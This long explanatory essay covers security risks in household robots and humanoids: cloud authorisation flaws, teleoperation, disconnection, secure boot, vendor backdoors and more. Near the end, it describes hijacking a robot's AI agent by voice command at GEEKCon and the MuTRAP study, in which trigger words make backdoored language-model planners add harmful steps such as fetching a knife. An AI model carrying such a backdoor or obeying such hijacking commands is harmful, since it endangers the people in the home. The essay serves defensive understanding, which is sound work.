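In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests companies' security by attacking their systems, calls the Shark flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what they may do. A hotel would make the same mistake if its door locks checked that a key card belonged to the hotel but not which room it was for.

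Azdoufal's DJI token was genuine, and so was the certificate that tokay0 copied, but neither company's cloud checked whether the caller was authorized to access the other robots. Unitree made the same mistake when its cloud unlocked a G1's Bluetooth key for any account. Energize Lab's failure was more basic, since some of its systems did not establish who was calling.

| Check on a command | What can happen without it | Who lacked it |
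|---|---|---|
| The caller is genuine | Anyone on the internet can send commands | Energize Lab, on some systems |
| The caller has a right to this robot | One customer can reach other customers' robots | DJI, SharkNinja, Unitree |
| The caller may give this kind of command | A caller with a small job gets a large power | SharkNinja, whose vacuums could command one another |

The last check matters even when a maker gets the others right. A vacuum has to report its battery level and receive cleaning orders, but it doesn't need to send orders to another vacuum. If SharkNinja had limited each certificate to what a vacuum needs to do, an attacker could have done much less with a stolen one.

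A company can easily overlook a missing ownership check, because the fault appears only when someone requests a robot that isn't theirs, and ordinary customers never do. Finding such a fault also takes less skill than it used to. Popular Science warns that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit software flaws. Azdoufal found DJI's missing check while trying to do something else.

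Because the error is on the maker's servers, the maker can correct it for every robot at once, but owners cannot correct it themselves. A Shark owner who read about the flaw in mid-July could do little except disconnect the vacuum.

A maker can also design the robot so that a mistake in the cloud is not enough to let an intruder control it. During set-up, the phone and the robot could exchange a secret key that the maker never receives. The phone would sign each command with that key, and the robot would reject any command without a valid signature. The cloud could still deliver or delay commands but could not forge them. This design would make some services harder to offer, such as letting company staff operate the robot, and an owner who lost the phone would have to set the robot up again in person. The protection would fail if an intruder could send the robot an update that removed the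 signature check.

### Teleoperation: remote control as a service

1X's teleoperation service for NEO lets a company expert control the robot from outside the house. The expert needs a live view from NEO's cameras to steer it, so an intruder who got hold of the expert's tools could watch the home and use the robot's two hands inside it.

Three kinds of intruder might get past the controls 1X describes: scheduled sessions, the owner's approval by voice or phone, light rings and off-limits rooms.

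Owners can pilot NEO remotely too, so someone who steals the owner's login might be able to control the robot without an expert session. If the owner's phone can approve a session, the approval is only as secure as the phone and the account on it.

An intruder on the expert's computer takes over the robot only after the owner has booked the session and admitted the expert, so the robot's lights look as they should. Someone watching might notice that the robot had stopped doing its task, such as folding laundry, but many people will book a session so that they don't have to be there.

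If the service that connects experts to homes had an authorisation flaw like DJI's, someone who found it could use a genuine account to reach robots that nobody had assigned to that account. Whether the owner's consent would still keep the intruder out depends on whether the robot or the cloud checks it. If NEO relies on the cloud to confirm consent, an intruder in the cloud can send a false approval, but a remote intruder could not press a button on the robot if the owner had to give consent that way.

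Voice approval has a weakness, because any loudspeaker in the room can produce a voice. Azdoufal was able to change the voice and words of a toy in someone else's home. Unless NEO can reliably tell its owner's voice from a recording or an imitation, a hijacked toy might be able to give the approval that lets an intruder in.

### From a vacuum to a machine with arms

The same authorisation errors can occur with humanoids, because they arise in account systems and message brokers, which work the same way for any kind of robot. Unitree has already made such an error with a humanoid. An attacker would also see more through a humanoid's cameras than through a vacuum's, because a humanoid's head is higher and it can climb stairs.

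The accounts of the three cases mention no injuries, but these robots were too small or weak to do much harm whatever the command, so the cases are almost no evidence of how dangerous a hijacked humanoid would be. A Romo might trip someone, and an Eiliko, which weighs about 230 grams according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, can do even less. NEO, by contrast, can lift 154 pounds. Its soft, low-force body may protect people from some blows, but it does not prevent harm that requires little force, such as unlocking the front door for a burglar.

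An attacker who got into a humanoid maker's cloud could reach far fewer robots for now, because very few humanoids work in homes. By comparison, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a single day.

Large attacks would also be harder to carry out with humanoids. One program can record thousands of camera feeds, but a person can pilot only one robot at a time, and slowly, judging by NEO's press trial. An attacker who wanted to move a whole fleet would probably use commands that need no pilot, such as a restart, which could make a two-legged robot fall. The attacker could also use the robots' own learned skills, though Figure's home trials suggest that these are not yet dependable. As makers improve those skills, they will become more useful to anyone who gains access to the fleet.

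How much an attacker could do through the cloud also depends on what the cloud is allowed to change. An intruder with access like that in the DJI case could order a humanoid to walk or grasp, but any limits on speed and grip that the robot enforces itself would still apply. Access like that in the SharkNinja case could remove those limits if they were ordinary programs on the computer the intruder controlled, and a false software update could do the same.

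## Removing the network connection

An intruder in a maker's cloud cannot command a robot that never contacts that cloud. In the DJI, SharkNinja and Energize Lab cases, disconnecting a robot would have kept the intruders away from it, even before anyone knew the flaws existed. Owners can also do this themselves in a few minutes by blocking the robot on their home router, whereas SharkNinja took twenty weeks to repair its servers.

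An owner who distrusts the maker has even more reason to keep a robot off the internet. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree shipped its Go1 robot dog with a hidden connection that let anyone spy on customers around the world. A better password would not have helped, because the connection was part of the product. Unitree's G1 humanoid sends status reports to outside servers, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it reconnects by itself whenever the link drops.

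Disconnection also reduces the number of possible attackers. A cloud flaw exposes a robot to anyone with an internet connection, including people who pick their victims at random. A Bluetooth attacker has to be near the home or control a device already there. That leaves neighbours, burglars, former partners and others with a reason to target this household, who may include the people the owner fears most.

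### Three degrees of disconnection

"Offline" can mean several things, and each removes different attacks.

| Degree | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No internet, but a home network | Commands, false updates and stolen teleoperation sessions that arrive through the maker's cloud | Other devices on the home network, Bluetooth, the remote control's radio, physical ports, speech and images |
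| No radio and no network cable | All attacks through a network or from a nearby transmitter | Physical ports, speech, images, and anything already hidden in the software or the AI model |
| A physical switch that connects the robot only for updates | The same attacks, while the switch is off | The same as with no radio, plus false updates and attacks during the connection |

An owner can try to reach the first degree by blocking the robot at the router. This doesn't work for a robot with its own mobile connection, such as NEO with its 5G radio, unless the owner can also switch off that connection.

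A local network can still leave a robot open to attack, as it has with industrial robots. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a flaw in the software of Universal Robots, which makes arms that work beside people. Anyone who could reach one of the robot's services could run commands on it without logging in. Company firewalls normally block access from the internet, but an infected computer on the same factory network could still reach the service. A home network also has laptops, televisions and perhaps a vacuum on it, and most households don't separate these devices.

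Some robots create their own Wi-Fi network, which an attacker can use without the internet. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes this problem in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Through another flaw, an attacker on that network could cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. No fix had been announced.

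An attacker can also put a robot online even if nobody has given it the owner's Wi-Fi password. In both Bluetooth takeovers of the G1, the attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings, so someone in the street could connect it to their own network. In the second takeover, UniBLEed, the attacker needed internet access to get the robot's key from Unitree's cloud, but the robot itself didn't have to be online.

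Owners may overlook the radio link between the G1 and its handheld remote control, which uses LoRa, a technology designed for small amounts of data. According to heise online's *39C3*, the security researchers Qu, Xu and Xiao found that this link had no encryption and only very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, they used it to control a G1 without touching the robot or knowing its pairing password. Unitree told them that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware. A G1 would therefore still have this weakness with every update installed and no internet, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection.

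Removing every radio would stop all these attacks. Software alone can't keep the radios off reliably, because an intruder with root access can turn them back on. A switch that cuts their power is safer, provided that no software can override it. With the radios removed or off, the robot would need a stop control that works without them, such as a button on its body.

Removing a robot's radios does not stop attacks through the sensors it uses to see and hear. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration in Taiwan by VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they held up a leaflet printed with words about combat in front of the smiling woman, the dog threw a punch. The leaflet could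 only select a movement that VicOne had already taught the dog, so whoever held it had much less power than an intruder with root access.

### The GEEKCon demonstration

The best-known test of an offline robot took place at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, in autumn 2025. The fullest account is in Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), a blog post from that November. It describes three steps:

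1. The hackers spoke to a robot that was connected to the internet. Through a flaw in its AI agent, the program that turns requests into actions, they gained full control of it.
2. The hijacked robot used a short-range radio signal to infect a second robot that had no internet connection. This took less than three minutes.
3. On the hackers' command, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin in the middle of the stage and punched it to the ground.

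The organisers confirm only part of this. GEEKCon lists a special award for Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu for using several previously unknown flaws to hijack robots remotely. Qu and Xu later examined the G1's remote control with a third researcher. The listing doesn't name the robots or describe the steps. Qu is a researcher and Xu an intern at DARKNAVY, the security company that organises GEEKCon, so the listing isn't independent confirmation.

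The type of radio is also uncertain. Fanatical Futurist says it was near-field communication (NFC), the technology in contactless bank cards. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only "short-range wireless signals". In the summary of their talk that December, Qu and colleagues name Bluetooth and LoRa, which they call "near-field radios", so "NFC" is probably a misunderstanding of that phrase. The difference matters in a home because Bluetooth can work from the next room, while NFC normally works only over a few centimetres.

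Better evidence that the team could quickly hijack a humanoid and make it attack comes from a newspaper reporter who saw it happen. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on its head changed from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao does not describe the infection of a second robot, so the evidence for that step still comes mainly from accounts of the GEEKCon event.

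If those accounts are right, being offline did not protect the second robot, because the first one was close enough to attack it by radio. Without a working radio, the second robot would have been safe from this attack. A switch for updates would have protected it too, as long as the switch was off at the time.

Cutting the first robot's internet connection might have stopped the attack at the start. Qu and colleagues describe the AI agent as running on the robot, but heise online reports that the G1 interprets voice commands with ChatGPT, which runs on outside servers. Both can be true if a program on the robot sends the words to those servers and carries out the instructions they return. In that case, an offline G1 could not have interpreted the hackers' sentence or its owner's requests.

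### What the flaw database can't tell an owner

A database of robot flaws, built by the Robotic Hacking Community with help from VicOne, seems to offer a way to measure how much disconnecting a robot helps. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the first analysis of the database assessed 1,134 records of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Attackers could exploit 897 of these (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 robot records, 167 (65.5%) were flaws that attackers could exploit over a network without a login.

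The figures of 79% for all the flaws and 65% for those in robots don't measure how many flaws an internet cut would close. The larger group includes attacks over Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi, which don't need the internet. It also includes drones and AI software, which may differ from household robots.

The smaller group has a similar problem, because "over a network" can mean over a local network rather than the internet. The Universal Robots flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which implies that attackers can exploit it over a network without a login. The company says its robots should not be directly reachable from the internet, and most attackers would first have to get into the factory's network. Laflamme's local-network attack on the G1 EDU also needs no login, and it works just as well when a house's internet connection is down.

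Removing the network connection could also protect against more than the 167 flaws. The other 88 may include some that an attacker can use over the internet after logging in or tricking the owner into clicking on something.

To count the flaws that each degree of disconnection removes, someone would have to sort the records by the connection each attack needs: the maker's cloud, the home network, Bluetooth, another radio or a physical port. That count still wouldn't measure risk. If a robot has ten flaws in its cloud connection and one in its Bluetooth set-up, taking it offline removes ten of the eleven, but a neighbour who can use the Bluetooth flaw may still gain full control.

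The figures on repairs matter more to an owner choosing between disconnection and updates. Only half of the robot flaws (127) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Some of the others may have fixes that nobody has checked, as seems to be the case with the latest G1 firmware. But even a robot that installs every update promptly may still have many known flaws that its maker hasn't fixed.

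### What an offline robot loses

The most serious loss is security patches. Attackers can study a flaw once it becomes public, and a robot that never updates will keep that flaw for as long as it is in use. A robot might work in a home for ten years and pass through several owners, any of whom might turn the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi back on.

The value of patches depends on how well the maker produces them. Qiao found that Unitree had set up a security department only in the second half of 2025, and that its Chinese competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not yet done so. DARKNAVY took control of one of Deep Robotics' four-legged robots in an hour. If a company has no security staff, owners lose less by taking its robots offline, since fewer patches are likely to come.

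An offline robot also misses software fixes unrelated to hacking. Xu told Qiao that a four-legged robot slammed into children at a Beijing exhibition in August 2025, and that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot. Qiao doesn't attribute either accident to hacking. If a maker found that a software fault had caused such an accident, it could fix every connected robot overnight, but it would have to persuade the owners of offline robots to update them.

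Disconnecting a robot also prevents its maker from stopping it remotely. A maker that discovers a dangerous fault, or an intruder in its own systems, can order connected robots to sit down and stay there until it has fixed the problem. With an offline robot, the maker can only write to the owner, if it knows who that is. However, an intruder who gained control of the remote stop could stop thousands of robots at once.

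Without an internet connection, the maker's experts also can't operate the robot remotely. Phone control could still work over the home network if the maker designed the app to connect to the robot directly instead of through the cloud.

Some users would struggle to cope with these losses at short notice. Recorded Future (2026), a cyber threat intelligence company, advises businesses to plan how they will keep working if they have to take a whole fleet of robots offline. A household that relies on a humanoid to help a disabled person out of bed would need such a plan even more than a warehouse would.

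### AI models that run on the robot

Whether a disconnected humanoid is still useful depends largely on where its AI model runs. A toy like Eiliko can't hold a conversation without its maker's servers, and the G1 would lose the voice control that depends on ChatGPT. Walking and balance still work because the locomotion computer is on the robot, since a distant server would respond too slowly to prevent a fall.

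Models that run entirely on the robot already exist. Figure announced in February 2025 that its Helix model ran on processors inside the robot. One part, with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), interprets the scene and the request several times a second. A second part, with 80 million parameters, turns the result into movements 200 times a second. That June, Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that works without a network connection.

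The main limitation of these models is their size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory, plus whatever it uses to process images. The robot must also power the processor from the same battery as its legs and get rid of the heat. A data centre can run a far larger model, which will often handle unusual objects and vague requests better. Google DeepMind described its larger model, which can also use the cloud, as the more capable of the two.

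A household robot may not need the larger model for most of its work. Recognising a cup and carrying it to the sink takes less general knowledge than answering questions about medicine. A maker could run the software for movement and familiar chores on the robot itself and use the cloud only for conversation. If the owner disconnected the robot, it would lose some of its ability to converse but could still do the dishes. This would also limit what an intruder in the cloud could do, as long as the robot only spoke the cloud's answers and never used them to control its motors.

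An onboard model removes the risk that someone will replace the model on the maker's servers, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. VicOne's leaflet would threaten an onboard model just as much, and a backdoor that someone hid in the model during training would remain. An agent like the one DARKNAVY attacked could be more dangerous with an onboard model, because a spoken trick would then work even when the robot was offline. The better repair is to deny the agent root access, so that even a successful trick can't give it full control of the computer.

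### Never updated, or connected briefly

An owner can keep a robot offline almost all the time and still install some patches by connecting it briefly. If a switch powers the radios for only half an hour each month, the robot is online about 0.07% of the time. An attacker who needs a live connection to watch through the cameras or steer the limbs could almost never reach it.

The danger doesn't fall by the same proportion, because some attacks need only one connection. An intruder who controls the maker's update server can wait for the robot to connect, and a single false update may install a program that acts weeks later, when the robot is offline. At a December 2025 talk covered by heise online, DARKNAVY presented a G1 whose movement software the team had changed so that the robot punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. A sound, a date or a picture can trigger such a program, and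 turning off the radios doesn't remove it.

The safety of the brief connection therefore depends on how well the robot checks what it receives. The maker should sign each update with a secret key that never leaves its control, and the robot should refuse anything without a valid signature. In early 2026, INCIBE recorded that an attacker could obtain the key material for Unitree's updates. The robot also has to refuse old versions. Otherwise an attacker could send it an old update that has a valid signature but contains flaws the maker has since fixed.

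While connected for an update, the robot could contact only the update server, refuse every incoming connection, and keep its motors unpowered until its radios are off again. An intruder who broke in while it was connected could not move it then, but might still leave malware behind. The owner could also download the update on a computer and carry it to the robot on a memory stick, so the robot would need no radio. The robot would still have to check the update's signature, because the computer or the stick might be infected.

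For a robot that keeps its Bluetooth, never updating is the worse choice. A G1 still running the September 2025 firmware would remain vulnerable to UniPwn, and anyone nearby could attack it using the key that the researchers published. Cutting only its internet connection would block the fix while leaving it open to attack over Bluetooth.

The case for installing updates is weaker if the robot has no working radio. Nobody can reach its Bluetooth flaws, so patching them adds little, and every update carries some risk of introducing something harmful. The robot needs updates mainly to fix faults in its movements and to block ways of tricking its AI model. An owner who is content with the chores it already does, and who has seen no safety warning from the maker, could reasonably go months without updating it.

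Most buyers will probably connect their robots at least sometimes to get the new skills that makers promise. If an intruder gets in during one of those connections, the harm depends on whether they can make lasting changes to the robot's software. A robot with a working secure boot would not start altered system software, and the owner could remove some infections by restarting it.

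## Locking root access

Fully locking root access requires secure boot as well as protections that make it hard for an intruder to gain root access. These protections depend on the robot's passwords, its updates and the permissions of every program on it.

### The parts of the lock

A maker can begin by removing every password and key shared by all its robots, such as the Bluetooth key behind UniPwn. Cybernews' *Not so Secure Boot* describes the same mistake by computer hardware makers, who left a test key in probably millions of devices when they should have replaced it before sale. Anyone who had the key could gain the highest privileges on those devices.

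The factory can instead give each robot its own random secret, from which the robot calculates its other keys. An attacker who opens one robot and reads its secret can then get into only that robot. Chips often store such secrets in *fuses*, tiny switches that the factory sets once and nobody can reset.

The robot should check the maker's signature on each update with a public key. That key can't create signatures, so someone who copies everything on the robot still can't sign a false update.

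The robot also needs a counter so that it can refuse old versions of its software. Every version carries a security number. If the counter is at 5, the robot accepts a version numbered 5 or higher and refuses one numbered 4, even if its signature is valid. When the maker repairs a serious flaw, it numbers the new version 6, and the robot raises its counter to 6 once that version has started properly.

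A counter made of fuses can only go up, and it can run out. With 32 fuses, one for each step, the maker can raise it only 32 times over the robot's life, so the maker has to save the steps for security repairs. Once an update has raised the counter, the owner can't return to the old version, even if the robot stumbles more with the new one.

The last part is *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the rights it needs for its job. A program that plays music needs access to the loudspeaker but not to the motors or the update system. If an intruder takes over that program, the operating system should block it from using anything but the loudspeaker.

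### From power-on to the first step

Engineers call the ROM program that begins secure boot a *root of trust*, because nothing checks it and every later check depends on it. Designs differ in detail, but a careful start-up would go roughly like this:

| Step | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The processor starts in ROM and reads the fuses | None | The processor stops if it can't read them |
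| ROM copies the first replaceable program from flash into memory inside the chip | The maker's public key matches the fuses, the signature is valid and the security number is high enough | ROM tries a backup copy, then stops or waits for signed repair software |
| That program loads the core of the operating system | Signature and security number | It starts an allowed backup version or a small repair system |
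| The operating system reads its other programs from flash | Each block of data matches a signed list of fingerprints | It refuses the altered block and may restart |
| The programs begin to run | Each has only the rights on its list | The operating system refuses the action |
| The locomotion computer asks for motor power | All earlier steps succeeded | The motors stay off |

The *fingerprint* is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the number, so the fuses need to store only the fingerprint of the public key.

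In the second row, ROM copies the program before checking it because an attacker who could write to the flash might otherwise swap the program between the check and the copy. The last row is specific to machines that move. A humanoid that fails its check while standing could fall over, so it should start up sitting or lying down.

These checks would stop the hidden start-up program that Makris described after UniPwn, because the altered start-up routine would fail them. But the maker can't sign Wi-Fi settings, room maps and learned preferences, because they change every day, and an intruder can hide instructions in them if a program treats that data as commands. The motor drives and cameras also have their own firmware, which needs separate checks.

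### Programs that already have root access

Both Bluetooth takeovers of the G1 exploited Unitree programs that already ran with root access, so disabling the root login wouldn't have stopped the attacks. Secure boot wouldn't have stopped them either, because the programs were genuine.

Least privilege would have made more difference. The set-up program only has to receive a network name and password and pass them on, so it could run under an account that can do nothing else. A second small program could check the text and change the network. Someone who took over the set-up program could still move the robot to a different network, which is serious, but couldn't replace the software that makes it walk.

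These restrictions depend on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to enforce them. TechRadar's *Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit in just five days* describes how the security company Calif used an AI model from Anthropic to combine two flaws and go from an ordinary user account to root access on a Mac. The Mac had Apple's newest M5 processor and a memory protection that, according to Calif, had taken Apple five years to build. An intruder who starts with few rights may therefore be able to gain more.

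A kernel flaw can also let an attacker in remotely. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model developed a working attack on Linux, the operating system inside many robots. The attack gave remote root access, without a login, to servers that accepted connections through a feature called Multipath TCP. Linux developers have repaired the kernel, but some of the packaged versions of Linux that companies build into products don't include the repair. Only robots that use Multipath TCP would be open to this attack, and they would stay exposed until their makers had tested the repaired kernel and sent it out.

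An intruder may not need root access to hurt someone. The program that makes a robot walk must be able to command the motors, so anyone who takes over that program can command them too. The researchers who hijacked a G1 through its handheld remote control used a link built for steering the robot. A lock therefore needs rules about which programs and devices may send movement commands. ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, includes such rules, but makers have to turn them on.

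### Signed software that opens the door

An attacker can also use a program with a valid signature to turn off the signature checks. In 2025 the security company Eclypsium found that about 200,000 computers made by Framework had this weakness. According to Cybernews, the computers came with a diagnostic tool that could read and change any part of memory before the operating system loaded. Because the tool had a trusted signature, secure boot allowed it to run. An attacker could then use it to disable the checks and install malware that would survive a restart.

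Framework released firmware updates and, according to Root.cz's *Framework distribuoval 200 000 počítačů se zranitelnostmi ve firmware UEFI*, added entries to a list of forbidden signatures that computers check during start-up. A computer that doesn't receive the new list will still trust the tool.

Robot makers also need powerful tools of this kind to calibrate joints and test motors at the factory. If a maker signs such a tool with the same key as its ordinary software, a copy that leaks from a repair shop will run on every robot the maker has sold. The maker could prevent this by making each signature valid for only one robot's serial number and only until a set date.

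### Flaws in the chip itself

No software update can remove a flaw in the ROM of a finished chip. In 2018, researchers published the best-known example, a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. In a recovery mode meant for repairs, the ROM accepted more data through the USB port than it had room for. Someone holding the console could use this to run unsigned software before the first signature check. Nvidia could correct the chips it had yet to make, but the millions of consoles already sold kept the flaw.

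Nvidia's current Jetson computers, which many robot makers use, still start from ROM and check the first program's key against a fingerprint stored in fuses. Nvidia leaves those fuses blank so that the company building the product can set its own key. If a robot maker skips this step, its robot has the hardware for secure boot but doesn't check the first program's key.

An attacker who has physical access to the chip can sometimes break the protection even when the ROM contains no programming error. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, handed out RP2350 chips at the DEF CON hacker conference and challenged people to extract a secret stored inside. Hackaday's *All The Attacks On The RP2350* (2025) describes how the winner, Aedan Cullen, disturbed the chip's security module at the right moment, which left two of the chip's processor cores running with full access to the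 protected area. Raspberry Pi could not fix the fault at the time because it was in the silicon.

A team from the security company IOActive read the secret with a focused ion beam, an expensive laboratory instrument. Hackaday notes that this works on all *antifuse* memory, a common type of one-time memory. The instrument is too expensive for most burglars, but a criminal group might pay for one if a single extracted key opened 100,000 robots. Giving every robot a different key would limit each extraction to one robot.

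A more recent case is Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust, the part that performs these start-up checks. A flaw in Caliptra shows how a well-examined root of trust can fail. It is not evidence that any household robot is vulnerable, because Caliptra is intended for data-centre chips, according to NCC Group (2023), a security company that Microsoft hired to audit it.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic's red team, which looks for security flaws, published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which describes asking AI models to look for places where software breaks its own rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), one model found that Caliptra's update process could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Developers patched the flaw before Anthropic published.

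This is probably the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), although neither account confirms the link. NVD describes the mistake that copying firmware before checking it should prevent. During an update, Caliptra's ROM didn't check that the new firmware was in the proper area of memory. An attacker could point the ROM to an area they could still write to, let the firmware pass its check, and then change the firmware before the chip loaded it.

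Caliptra also produces *attestation*, a signed report that lets another computer check which software has started. After the attack, the report would still show the fingerprint of the original firmware. If a robot had a flaw like this, its maker's servers could keep listing it as healthy after the hijacking.

The attacker first needed control of the firmware on a companion processor, which helps explain why Caliptra's developers rated the severity at only 5.6 out of 10. But *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws, describes another error that let an update to that firmware skip verification. Both flaws affected version 2.1.0, so an attacker might have used the second to gain the control needed for the first, though neither record describes anyone doing so.

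Caliptra's makers can replace the firmware that skipped the verification, even on chips already in use. The other flaw is in ROM, so corrected code helps only chips not yet made. To protect existing chips, a company would have to keep attackers off the companion processor or block access to the exposed memory. The company may also be unsure which chips are affected, because OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists version 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one.

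NCC Group's audit probably came too early to catch the ROM flaw. The flaw involves the external staging area, a feature that CHIPS Alliance, which publishes Caliptra's specifications, lists among the changes in version 2.1. A robot maker that relies on an old audit likewise risks missing flaws in features added since.

### The maker's own access

Blocking outsiders from root access doesn't remove access that the maker keeps for itself. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) describes CloudSail, a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The service started when the robot did and opened a tunnel through the home router. Anyone with a valid key to the service, including Unitree, could then take complete control of the dog and reach other devices on the owner's network. Unitree didn't mention the service in the manuals or ask owners to agree to it.

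CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions had the remote access service, from the $2,500 Air to the $8,500 Edu sold to research institutions. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* adds that the service became active once the robot detected an internet connection.

According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree received a first warning about a suspected hidden service in December 2023. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025, and two days later Unitree cancelled the known key without an announcement. That key no longer opened the tunnel, but the service stayed on the robots, so the tunnel would work again if Unitree issued a new key.

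Secure boot would not have stopped CloudSail. The service was part of Unitree's own software, so Unitree would have signed it and every robot would have started it as genuine. AHA! advised owners to remove the service, and a strict lock could have prevented them from doing so. Removing it required a command window on the dog's onboard computer, which owners could open only because the dog had a standard username and password. AHA! considers that login arguably a security hole in its own right.

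Makers have legitimate reasons for remote access, such as diagnosing a faulty joint without collecting a 90-pound robot. They could disclose this access, keep it off by default and require the owner to press a button on the robot for each session. But a maker, or a government pressuring it, could still send altered software to one household through the update system. This would be harder to hide if the robot accepted only updates whose cryptographic fingerprints appeared in a public log, because researchers could see that a special version existed and ask what it was for.

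### Who should hold the keys

The strongest evidence that outsiders need access to a robot's software comes from researchers. The Alias Robotics team had to get into the G1's software to read its status reports. Without that access, they could probably have seen only where the data went and how much was sent.

A maker could give approved researchers access without opening every robot, but it would then be choosing who examines its products. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had bad experiences communicating with Unitree about the Go1, even before UniPwn. An approval scheme would be more convincing if an independent body ran it.

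If the maker goes bankrupt or ends support after five years, nobody else can sign a repair for a locked robot. Owners and repairers worry that a $20,000 machine may then keep a known flaw for as long as it is used. Makers reply that a badly calibrated arm can injure someone, and that the tools for fitting a new arm would also help a thief. These risks justify testing repaired robots, but they don't require the maker to be the only repairer. A maker could let independent workshops calibrate parts without giving them root access, and could deposit its signing key with a third party so that repairs can still be signed if it closes.

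The main argument for the lock is that root access gives the same control to anyone who gets it. If an owner can unlock the robot from a phone, so can someone who steals the phone. A previous owner could install a hidden program before selling the robot. The owner can also be the attacker, for example a violent partner who wants to use the robot against someone else in the home.

Supporters of open access can point out that the locks on Unitree's robots have obstructed owners without keeping skilled intruders out. An owner who relies on a security flaw to get in, as Laflamme did with his Go2, has a reason to refuse the update that fixes it, and refusing leaves the robot open to anyone else who knows about the flaw. Giving owners official root access would remove that reason to refuse.

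Some phones and laptops already let their owners unlock root access, which erases the personal data on the device and makes it display a warning at every start. A humanoid could require someone to press a switch inside its body while the motors are off, then erase its maps and saved logins and show a coloured light for as long as it stayed unlocked. A second-hand buyer could restore the signed software and lock the robot again. Remote attackers couldn't press the switch, and other people in the home could see from the light that the robot was unlocked, provided that the unlocked software couldn't turn the light off.

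This arrangement would serve researchers and most owners well, but it wouldn't protect a household from an owner who intends harm. To prevent that harm, unlocking the robot must not let the owner change whatever limits its strength and speed. A maker could also put a second computer in the robot for owners' own programs. Those programs could request movements but wouldn't have root access to the locomotion computer.

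A researcher inspecting a robot often needs only to read its software, and a maker could allow this at much less risk than allowing changes. Reading the files can reveal an undisclosed connection like the Go1's. It is much less useful for the AI model, because its file consists of billions of numbers, and a researcher can't read them to find out what the robot will do when it sees a particular object.

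## Hidden triggers in the robot's AI model

An attacker can hijack a robot without breaking into it by hiding a backdoor in its AI model before the maker installs the model. When the backdoor's trigger appears, the model outputs actions the attacker trained into it, even if the robot's passwords, radios and start-up checks all work properly.

### MuTRAP: a trigger word and a toy knife

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into *task planners*, programs that turn a request such as "serve an apple" into a list of steps. The team, from Binghamton University in New York State, released the work in April 2025 and presented it at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

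Robots with such planners usually rely on a general language model on a central server. Someone adapts it to kitchens or warehouses by *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the job. In MuTRAP, fine-tuning leaves the large model unchanged and produces a small set of extra numbers, which the robot uses with every request to steer the model's answer. The backdoor is in these extra numbers, so inspecting the large model would not reveal it.

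The attacker has to supply the training examples or control the fine-tuning before the robot goes into use, and later get the trigger word into a request. They don't need access to the robot's hardware or the server's model. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says an attacker just needs to know the application and the model's architecture. The paper's conditions are stricter, because an attacker who knew both still couldn't plant this backdoor without influencing the training.

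The team tested seven openly available models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, on household tasks. When a request contained a trigger word, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. The score is the share of the three harmful steps included in each plan, averaged across plans, so a plan that included fetching the knife but not making the cut would still score two thirds. Even at the lowest score, at least 91.9% of the plans must have contained all three steps (100 − 3 × 2.7). Without a trigger word, the models scored at least 99.4% for leaving out harmful steps.

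The backdoor barely changed the models' average success at ordinary tasks. Five of the models planned six simple tasks in a simulated home, and each had a slightly higher average success rate with the backdoor than without it. Success rates on individual tasks rose and fell by much more. Llama-2's success rate at using a computer, for example, fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success rate at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. The higher averages are therefore probably due to chance, but a maker who looked only at averages would have no reason to suspect the model.

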